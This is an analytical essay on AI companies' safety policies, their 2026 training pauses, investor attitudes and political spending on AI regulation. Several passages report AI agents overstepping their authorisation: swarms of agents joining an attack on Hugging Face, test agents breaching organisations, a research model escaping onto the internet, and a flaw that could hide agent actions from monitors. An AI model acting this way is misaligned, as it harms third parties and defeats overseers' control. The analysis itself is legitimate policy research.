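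The companies' written policies are becoming more alike. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's framework of June 2026 both have sections on identifying, analysing and accepting "systemic risk", and both cover the same four dangers: weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. xAI credits its terms to the European code. The similarity is probably due more to the law than to the founders' beliefs. The details still differ, as only OpenAI's framework has separate sections on risk tiers and on who is responsible for managing risk.

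### Stated views and recorded practice

The table compares what each company or its leader has said with what its most recent documents and releases show.

| Company | Stated view | Recorded practice | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropic | Verdon wants AI built fast and spread widely | Designs chips and has released no frontier model | Impossible to judge |
| Nous Research | Most refusals are censorship | Low refusal rates, open weights, no dangerous-capability tests in the Hermes 4 report | Close |
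| Mistral | Mensch doubts that runaway AI is a real danger | Open weights and no published framework or danger tests for Mistral Large 3, but signatures on the Seoul commitments and the European code | Close, except for the signatures |
| xAI | Musk warns that AI may be catastrophic but also dislikes censorship | System card for Grok 4.20, no test for automated AI research, no numbers in the June 2026 framework, failures with images | Poor on danger, closer on censorship |
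| OpenAI | Altman has warned of extinction and, since the summer, talks of pacing development | Broad tests by named outsiders, finished after wide internal use; no manipulation test for GPT-5.5 | Partial |
| Anthropic | Amodei warns of severe danger and wants strict testing | Tests for all five dangers and limited access to some models, but no independent audit | Fairly close |

Nous comes closest to acting on its stated views, and its report contains the evidence. Mistral's missing framework also fits Mensch's doubts about the danger, but a company that doesn't believe the danger is real had no need to sign two sets of promises about it. Mistral may have signed to help its reputation or its relations with governments, or because some of its staff take the danger more seriously than Mensch does.

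Musk is the hardest founder to classify. A list of founders who reject caution probably wouldn't include him, yet in 2025 xAI released its flagship model with less public evidence of testing than OpenAI or Anthropic usually provides. His dislike of censorship might explain why Grok answers so many requests and why xAI allowed sexual images, but it can't explain the missing system card, because publishing test results doesn't censor anyone.

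## Decisions to pause or continue training in 2026

Stopping a training run lets rivals catch up, whereas writing a system card takes only some staff time. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had to decide whether to stop training after agents they had built got into other organisations' computers without permission. Their decisions are better evidence of how companies behave under pressure than any manifesto, though hardly any declared accelerationists had to make a similar decision.

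### Agents that broke into real systems

The most serious incident was the July attack on Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. OpenAI then reviewed what its other agents had been doing. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

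Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article openly hostile to the company, adds that the UK's AI Security Institute logged 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs late that month, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

The agents did the worst of this during tests, before the companies released them to customers. Delaying the release would not have prevented it, so the companies had to consider stopping their own training and testing.

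### What the companies stopped

The table lists the main pauses and delays of 2026 that companies disclosed or the press reported.

| Company | What it stopped or held back | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and the hacking ability of a coming model, Astra |
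| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking skills, and some riskier training | Disclosed on 31 August; the training pause lasted several weeks | Alignment and security |
| Meta | A Muse model | Disclosed in September | Safety and security |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
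| OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security and alignment |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI moved resources into safety during the August pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

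The second reason may have been a legal one, whatever Sam Altman thought about the danger. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches that level, and California's law binds the company to its own framework.

The August pause was also partial and hard for outsiders to follow. OpenAI began rolling out Astra to selected customers on 3 September. In mid-September, *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express still described the largest training run as on hold, although OpenAI says it restarted the run on 28 August.

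### The eleven days in September

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, where it contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but did not announce this until 23 October. For three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought training was still paused.

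During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access. OpenAI repaired the flaws and now trains its frontier models without internet access.

OpenAI knew how to use this pause, and the work of patching software took less than two weeks. The accelerationist argument that delay achieves nothing if nobody knows how to use the time therefore doesn't apply here. But this case doesn't justify a long pause, because patching software is much easier than working out why agents misbehave.

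The repairs may also be incomplete. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, said in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked this.

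OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. This was probably a bigger sacrifice, since OpenAI can earn nothing from the general public on a model it doesn't release. OpenAI kept releasing other models, however. In October the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a user who ranked a related model, GPT-6.1 Sol, among the best available.

Even if both of OpenAI's training pauses had been complete, they would have totalled about 25 days, or 7 per cent of the year. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Aamir Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. OpenAI therefore gave up less by pausing than it appears, because a company short of computing power can use some of the chips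 from a postponed training run to serve paying customers. This does not make its safety reasons false.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the whole industry to slow down. His title, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), comes from the employees' July letter. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and researchers would have learned little from studying them. Current models can do both, so he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

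He gives two reasons for urgency. The first is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is his fear that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, a forecast he does not support with a calculation.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second may break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product, so he wants the government's help with it.

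This is close to Nick Bostrom's advice to move quickly towards the capability and slow down just before reaching it. It is a good answer to people who say that nobody can make an AI safer before it exists. But it also lets a company race for years and then say it is time to slow down when it is ahead. Karpf (2026) makes roughly this complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he doesn't want it to set the pace.

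### Who agreed and who objected

Altman agreed the same day and promised to let in outside evaluators too. He had already told his staff that a pause coordinated with rivals was possible. But he saw no need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules, and he later said that "pacing" did not mean "stopping", according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. He expected progress to stay rapid but thought it should be slower than it otherwise would be, because good safeguards are costly.

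Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. Their support did not commit either of them to stopping anything. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that each laboratory should police itself without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. He said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security.

David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, replied to OpenAI and Anthropic, "You guys are the frontier", and said that if they thought their unreleased models were dangerous, they could agree not to build superintelligence. He is right that a company can stop its own training without a new law, as OpenAI showed a week later. But a company that stops alone can't prevent a rival from building the same thing, and Amodei wants governments to solve that problem.

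The investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving, since a slowdown helps companies that are already ahead. Trump also rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a passage in which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to keep China down. The plan will have trouble reaching its third step because Washington and Beijing each think it would benefit the other.

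The best-known declared accelerationists, Marc Andreessen, Guillaume Verdon and Garry Tan, seem to have said little about the essay, and none made a widely reported reply. Their general views are clear, though. Andreessen's claim that any delay causes deaths would apply even to an 11-day pause, and Verdon said in mid-2026 that people lack the power to stop progress. a16z also lists an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause", in which Eddy Lazzarin talks to Theo Jaffee, though Amodei says he doesn't want an AI pause either.

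After Amodei published a sequel in November, the accelerationist response came from Brivael Le Pogam, a less famous founder whose AI video startup Argil went through Tan's incubator. He objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and he called the plan "Skynet with a press office". The objection is a new version of Verdon's fear of central control. It is a fair point about the officials, but it applies much less to the outside evaluators, who would report what they found and could not switch anything off.

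### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress on safety and security was too slow. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, Anthropic also held back the general release of some advanced models but continued smaller research projects.

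Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers usually stay within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The pace of research adds to the loss. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR had estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as Anthropic would have made in about 12 weeks the year before.

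Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The critic still believes that Anthropic moved something, because its October share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. That reasoning seems right. The prospectus also gives a motive that accelerationists would recognise, protecting the model's weights from theft, since stolen weights would be a loss to shareholders as well as a danger to the public.

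Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but an index provider was adding the stock to its lists that day, which forces some funds to buy, so we can't infer from the price what investors thought of the delay.

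The company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This could matter more than the six weeks if the staff stay in those roles after January.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop a more capable one. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer.

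A fixed wait after each new model slows development more as AI gets better at research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs 120 days to build its next model, and that each model halves the time needed for the one after. Five models would take about 230 days, and the company would build the fifth in about a week. A 14-day wait after each of the first four would raise the total to about 290 days. A 60-day wait would raise it to about 470 days, and a 90-day wait to about 590. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep using an older model during each wait.

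Anthropic's version exempts safety research and lets the company decide what counts as safety research, which leaves a large gap. More fundamentally, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic tries to lead the race so that others will copy its good practices, but its lead also pushes them to race. He believes those practices are still far too weak, which would make this a bad tradeoff.

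A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal. (Brockman has also helped fund a political group that opposes many state AI laws.) OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become, and for capability thresholds that a developer could cross only after showing that its safeguards work. Altman and Brockman complain that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that they paused without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

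Altman and Brockman suggest starting with perplexity to measure capability. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is hard to dispute, provided every company uses the same text and allows for differences in how models divide words. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning in August, so a limit based on perplexity alone might miss the kind of training that worried it most. Altman and Brockman say they would also use other tests.

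### The companies that carried on

According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Hassabis had supported a slower pace. Google may still have built them more slowly than it could have, but it didn't visibly give up anything as a result of his support.

There seems to be no public record of Musk's xAI pausing training for safety in 2026. The company released Grok 4.7 the same month Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. He held back Grok 4.8 in November, saying it wasn't good enough.

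There seems to be no record of a safety pause at Mistral either. Its models are less capable than the leaders', so it had less reason to stop. Without a published safety framework from Mistral, outsiders can't tell what test result would make it stop. Companies don't have to announce pauses, so xAI or Mistral may have paused quietly.

Meta released a model called Muse Wonder in October, which may or may not be the one it had delayed. Zuckerberg rejected a joint slowdown but still held a model back, so a founder's hostility to collective restraint is a poor guide to whether his own company will ever delay a model.

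### Who faced the choice

Most declared accelerationists do not run companies that train frontier models. Verdon makes chips, and Andreessen and Tan invest. They could fund a company that refused to pause, but none of them had his own frontier training run to stop in 2026.

The companies that paused training differ from the others in too many ways for a comparison to show why they paused. OpenAI and Anthropic have leaders who warn about AI, but their agents also carried out the known break-ins. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was examining both companies and other laboratories, and a Senate inquiry into OpenAI had begun earlier that month. Researchers were resigning in public, and Anthropic was about to sell shares. Any of these might be enough to make a company pause for a few weeks. No comparable break-in by agents from xAI or Mistral seems to have become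 public, so nobody knows what Musk or Arthur Mensch would have done after one.

Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that beliefs about AI's dangers influenced these decisions, because according to Amodei, no incident forced it. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but OpenAI announced the pauses only after its agents had attacked another company, so his stated opinion about the danger can't have been enough to cause them.

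## Venture investment and political spending

Investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan help decide which companies can afford to train a frontier model. Investors who reject caution can act on that belief by choosing whom to fund, writing conditions into contracts, voting on company boards where they have a seat, advising founders in private, and criticising people in public.

An investor who refuses to fund a reckless startup may do little to stop it, because the founder can usually ask another. Suppose ten firms could back the startup, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of doing so. The startup then has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one backer. If five of the firms refuse, its chance falls only to 67 per cent. Cautious investors therefore need most of their rivals to join them, and in 2023 some tried to persuade them to.

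### The pledge of November 2023

On 14 November 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit chaired by Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture firm General Catalyst, launched voluntary commitments for AI startups and their investors. Axios (2023) reported that 35 investors had signed and that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, took part in the launch. Bloomberg's *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023) reported that the signatories promised to "forecast AI risks and benefits" and to "audit and test to ensure product safety". Government Technology reports that big developers had already made promises to the White House, and that Raimondo wanted such commitments "throughout the ecosystem".

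Andreessen answered "Absolutely not" on X, according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023), which also reports a wider backlash. The newsletter Ben's Bites wrote in *Responsible Innovation Lab* that the signatories were "getting roasted left and right" and mentioned posts that treated their names as a list of investors to avoid. Those posts were a kind of threat, since the most sought-after founders can choose among investors. There seems to be no record of a signatory losing a deal for having signed.

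The pledge committed firms to very little, and they faced no penalty for ignoring it. It is unclear from Andreessen's two words whether he objected to the testing, to the government's involvement or to making promises jointly with competitors. He had listed "risk management" among his enemies a month earlier, so he may have objected to all three.

### What a16z has funded

The pledge does not seem to have led its signatories to back different companies from a16z, which rejected it. In December 2023, a16z led a €385 million investment in Mistral, and General Catalyst, the firm behind the pledge, took part. General Catalyst led Mistral's next round six months later. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework but has still not done so.

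a16z has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. Its most surprising investment, for a firm whose co-founder likens delay to murder, is in Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever founded that company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. They said it would have one product, a safe superintelligence, and would sell nothing else first. In September 2024 a16z, Sequoia Capital and others put in $1 billion, when the company had about ten employees. Gross had even belonged to the working group behind Taneja's coalition, according to a document from Responsible Innovation Labs.

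This is evidence against the idea that a16z avoids founders who care about safety. It is much weaker evidence that the firm values safety work, because Sutskever is one of the most accomplished researchers in the field and many investors would have funded almost any project of his. The founders also said they would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and an accelerationist could accept most of that. a16z's partners object mainly to rules that other people impose, and Sutskever had set his own.

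Grants are better evidence of belief than investments, because the donor gets no shares. In August 2023 a16z gave grants to a handful of people working on open models, including Nous Research and Eric Hartford, a programmer known for retraining models to stop refusing requests. The firm evidently wanted such models to exist, though good free models also help the startups it invests in. Sharing Andreessen's philosophy evidently does not guarantee a founder investment from a16z. When Guillaume Verdon's Extropic raised its first $14 million that year, Kindred Ventures led the round.

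### Whether funding terms discourage safety work

No public evidence shows a16z or any other investor using contract terms to discourage safety work. Venture contracts are private, so such terms could exist without outsiders knowing. An explicit written ban on testing would be strange, though, because it would expose the investor to losses from a faulty product, and a founder who later fell out with the investor could publish it.

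Ordinary investment terms could have a similar effect without mentioning safety. A startup with $90 million that spends $5 million a month has 18 months to achieve whatever the next investors want to see. Three extra months of testing would use up a sixth of that time. If part of the money arrives only after a product launch, the founder has even more reason to hurry. Such terms might come from an investor who has never thought about AI risk or from one who signed the 2023 pledge. Safe Superintelligence had the opposite arrangement. It raised a billion dollars with ten people and no product to launch, and a16z was one of the investors.

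Private advice and board votes are even harder to trace than contracts. Political spending is easier to trace because American law requires many donors to disclose what they give.

### Little Tech and SB 1047

Ben Horowitz announced in December 2023 that a16z would support candidates who favoured technology and oppose any who wanted to "choke off important technologies". In July 2024 he and Andreessen published *The Little Tech Agenda*, which called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. They rely largely on the regulatory-capture argument that rules help big companies at the expense of small ones. a16z itself manages tens of billions of dollars, but many of the companies it invests in are small.

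By then the firm was fighting SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) calls Casado, an a16z partner, "a particularly forceful voice" among the investors who opposed the bill. Tan's Y Combinator also campaigned against it. Wiener complained that both firms had spread a false claim that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. The criminal penalty in the bill was for lying to the state.

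Hardly any startup spends $100 million on a single model, so the bill would have exempted nearly all of Little Tech. Many startups build on Meta's open-weight models, and the better objection was that Meta might stop publishing them if it risked liability for what other people did with altered copies.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He said that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He did not adopt the Little Tech argument. Opposition from a16z probably contributed to the veto, but the bill could easily have failed without it, because Google, Meta, OpenAI and several Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill.

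That December, according to Brice, Casado said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation about regulation. A year after the veto, Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which relies more on disclosure than on liability. The campaign against SB 1047 may therefore have weakened California's eventual law and delayed it by a year, but it did not prevent it.

### Leading the Future

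A far more expensive campaign followed in August 2025, when the super PAC Leading the Future launched with plans to spend $100 million on friendly politicians in both parties, according to Fortune (2025). A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants Congress to replace state AI laws with one light set of national rules, which it called a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework" in its first advertising announcement (Leading the Future, 2025).

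Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. A page from Rep. Ted Lieu's office also lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, the investor Ron Conway, and the AI company Perplexity. The group later announced commitments of $140 million, but its main committee had received about $76 million by the end of June 2026.

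*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. Fairshake's organisers built a huge fund, rewarded allies in both parties and punished a few opponents as a warning to the rest. AI was harder to campaign for. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) notes that the first advertisement supporting Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, did not directly mention AI. It also cites a Gallup poll from September 2025 in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development.

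### Brockman's second cheque

Brockman's gift was awkward for OpenAI because Leading the Future opposed regulating a technology that OpenAI was by then warning about. At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to explain the company's links to the super PAC. OpenAI responded on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), saying that the Brockmans had given in a personal capacity, that the company had donated to no super PAC, and that no outside group spoke for it.

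Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes OpenAI's distance from the super PAC. Lehane advised on setting it up. Nathan Leamer, who runs its affiliated non-profit Build American AI, named OpenAI in a text message as one of his four funders and later said that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that OpenAI had paid anything. Leamer may simply have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman. Even so, if someone paid by the network confused the two, members of Congress probably did too.

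The Brockmans had promised the super PAC $50 million in total, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that at the end of September Brockman told staff he had no plans to pay the second half, because the group had become "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his decision to pressure from staff. In November, Brockman said he believed that safety and innovation "go hand-in-hand" and that people had come to see the super PAC as opposed to that, according to Mint's *OpenAI had 'rough' first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*.

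His explanation concerns the group's reputation more than its policies, so it is weak evidence that he changed his mind about regulation. The withdrawal is better evidence of his employees' influence. They had no vote on his private donations, but his company competes for researchers and has to consider their views, so they were able to make one of the industry's largest political donors stop.

### Anthropic and the opposing groups

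Public First, a rival network, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in late 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million to its non-profit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that "vast resources" had gone to opposing groups, and that it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards.

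Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the money would back candidates. But when the company gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) stated that neither donation could be used to influence an election. The restriction achieves less than it appears to, because if Anthropic pays for Public First's policy work, the group can spend other donors' money on campaigns.

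*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026) reported that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, a quarter of it from Anthropic. Public First Action does not name its other donors, and Build American AI does not name its donors either. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC allied with Public First Action, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Anthropic employees gave another $2.15 million in one quarter, according to *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* (Hindustan Times).

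Some OpenAI employees funded a third group, Guardrails Alliance. According to an article reproduced by the Center for Political Accountability (2026), the group had received about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly a hundredth of what Leading the Future's main committee had raised. People who listed OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to three candidates who had written or promoted state AI laws.

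The table compares the two big networks. The spending totals and win counts come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report written when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen, $25 million; Horowitz, $25 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million, not for elections; Amodei, $1 million |
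| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The side that wanted more regulation therefore spent slightly more. The writer Molly White, who tracks this spending, reports a smaller total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, but she counts only House and Senate races.

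### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier model safety, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was far from leading a crowded field until the attack gave him "a nice boost".

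Bores finished second in the Democratic primary in June 2026. The $8 million campaign against him may have caused his defeat, but his supporters at Public First spent almost twice as much, and the attack had helped make him a serious candidate. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed a prominent opponent without getting a friendlier representative for the district.

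Its real aim may have been to frighten other politicians, as Fairshake had done. That effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the bills that legislators were too afraid to propose. But Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, both ran for Congress in 2026 with help from Public First and won.

### The November results

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 85 per cent of their races, but many ran in safe seats. If 40 of the 48 candidates had each had a 98 per cent chance of winning without the group's help, and the other eight had each had an even chance, about 43 would have been expected to win, slightly more than the 41 who did. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending before the election went to contested general-election races.

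When the group did take a risk, it usually lost. It and an allied committee spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), or $4.1 million according to Bloomberg. Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

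Graham might well have lost even without the industry's support. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Democrats won across the country. Several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. That view probably helped candidates who wanted regulation, but Public First could not have bought it with $63 million.

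Money probably did more in the primaries, and some of the candidates Leading the Future supported may owe their seats to it. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising persuade almost nobody in general elections, where most voters already have a party. Primary voters can't choose by party and may know little about the candidates. Leading the Future spent more than $1 million on Melissa Bean, a Democrat who won her primary in Illinois. It also spent $1.4 million on four Texas Republicans, all of whom won or reached a runoff, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

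Candidates the super PAC supports do not always oppose AI regulation. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Conway said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future still plans to spend in 2028.

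### State laws and the federal override

Leading the Future most wants a law that overrides state AI rules, which Congress had rejected before the group existed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. That autumn Republicans tried to attach an override to the annual defence bill. Build American AI and Leading the Future ran a $10 million campaign for an override, but this attempt also failed.

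Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The White House had favoured overriding state AI laws for months, so Trump would probably have signed the order without the super PAC's help.

States continued to pass AI laws. That same month, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. She had cut it back to resemble California's SB 53, and lobbying by technology companies may explain some of the cuts. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which also covers frontier models.

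Leading the Future and Build American AI then changed their position. Transformer reports that Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after it passed, and that Leading the Future, the super PAC, endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against the man who wrote it. OpenAI had recently begun supporting both laws, while the American Innovators Network, another group that a16z supports, had opposed them. The super PAC seems to have followed OpenAI or public opinion on state laws rather than its largest donors.

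Its best remaining hope is that Congress does nothing. After the election its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Opponents need only 41 senators to block a bill, so even modest access could help them a lot. But an ordinary bill to override state laws also needs 60 votes, so those laws stay if neither side can reach that number.

### The White House accord

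On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that safety campaigners and some Democrats attacked him for dismissing its lack of legal force.

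Political donations do not explain the accord's timing well. It came 17 days after Amodei published his essay on slowing down and nine days after one of OpenAI's models escaped onto the internet. Donations may better explain why the accord was weak. Miller and colleagues count $116 million in contributions from Andreessen and Horowitz over the election cycle, mostly to Republicans, and $50 million from the Brockmans. Most of this money went to groups other than Leading the Future, including $25 million from the Brockmans to Trump's own super PAC. Donors who give this much get a hearing at the White House. But Trump had publicly rejected binding limits, and he wanted to beat China whatever his donors thought.

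The accord resembles the 2023 pledge but adds an outside auditor. If Andreessen objects to all voluntary promises, he should object to this one too. The companies that signed it have a mixed record of keeping promises, since xAI broke a limit in its own safety policy about a week after setting it. Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty, while under SB 53 California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own published framework.

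## Whether belief or incentive explains what companies do

A founder may neglect safety precautions because he thinks they do more harm than good. He may also neglect them because they cost money, a rival is ahead, he can't find the staff, or he dislikes chatbots that refuse to answer. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
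|---|---|---|
| Conviction that caution does harm | The company skips precautions even when they are cheap or would pay | It adds them as soon as customers or courts reward them |
| Profit | Precautions shrink when they cost sales and grow when buyers want them | It gives up revenue to avoid a precaution |
| Competition | The company hurries most when rivals are close, and slows down if they do | It is just as careless with a comfortable lead |
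| Lack of money or staff | Testing grows as the company gets richer | It tests less than poorer companies do |
| Dislike of content restrictions | Few refusals, but normal tests for hacking or loss of control | It also neglects tests that limit nothing a user sees |

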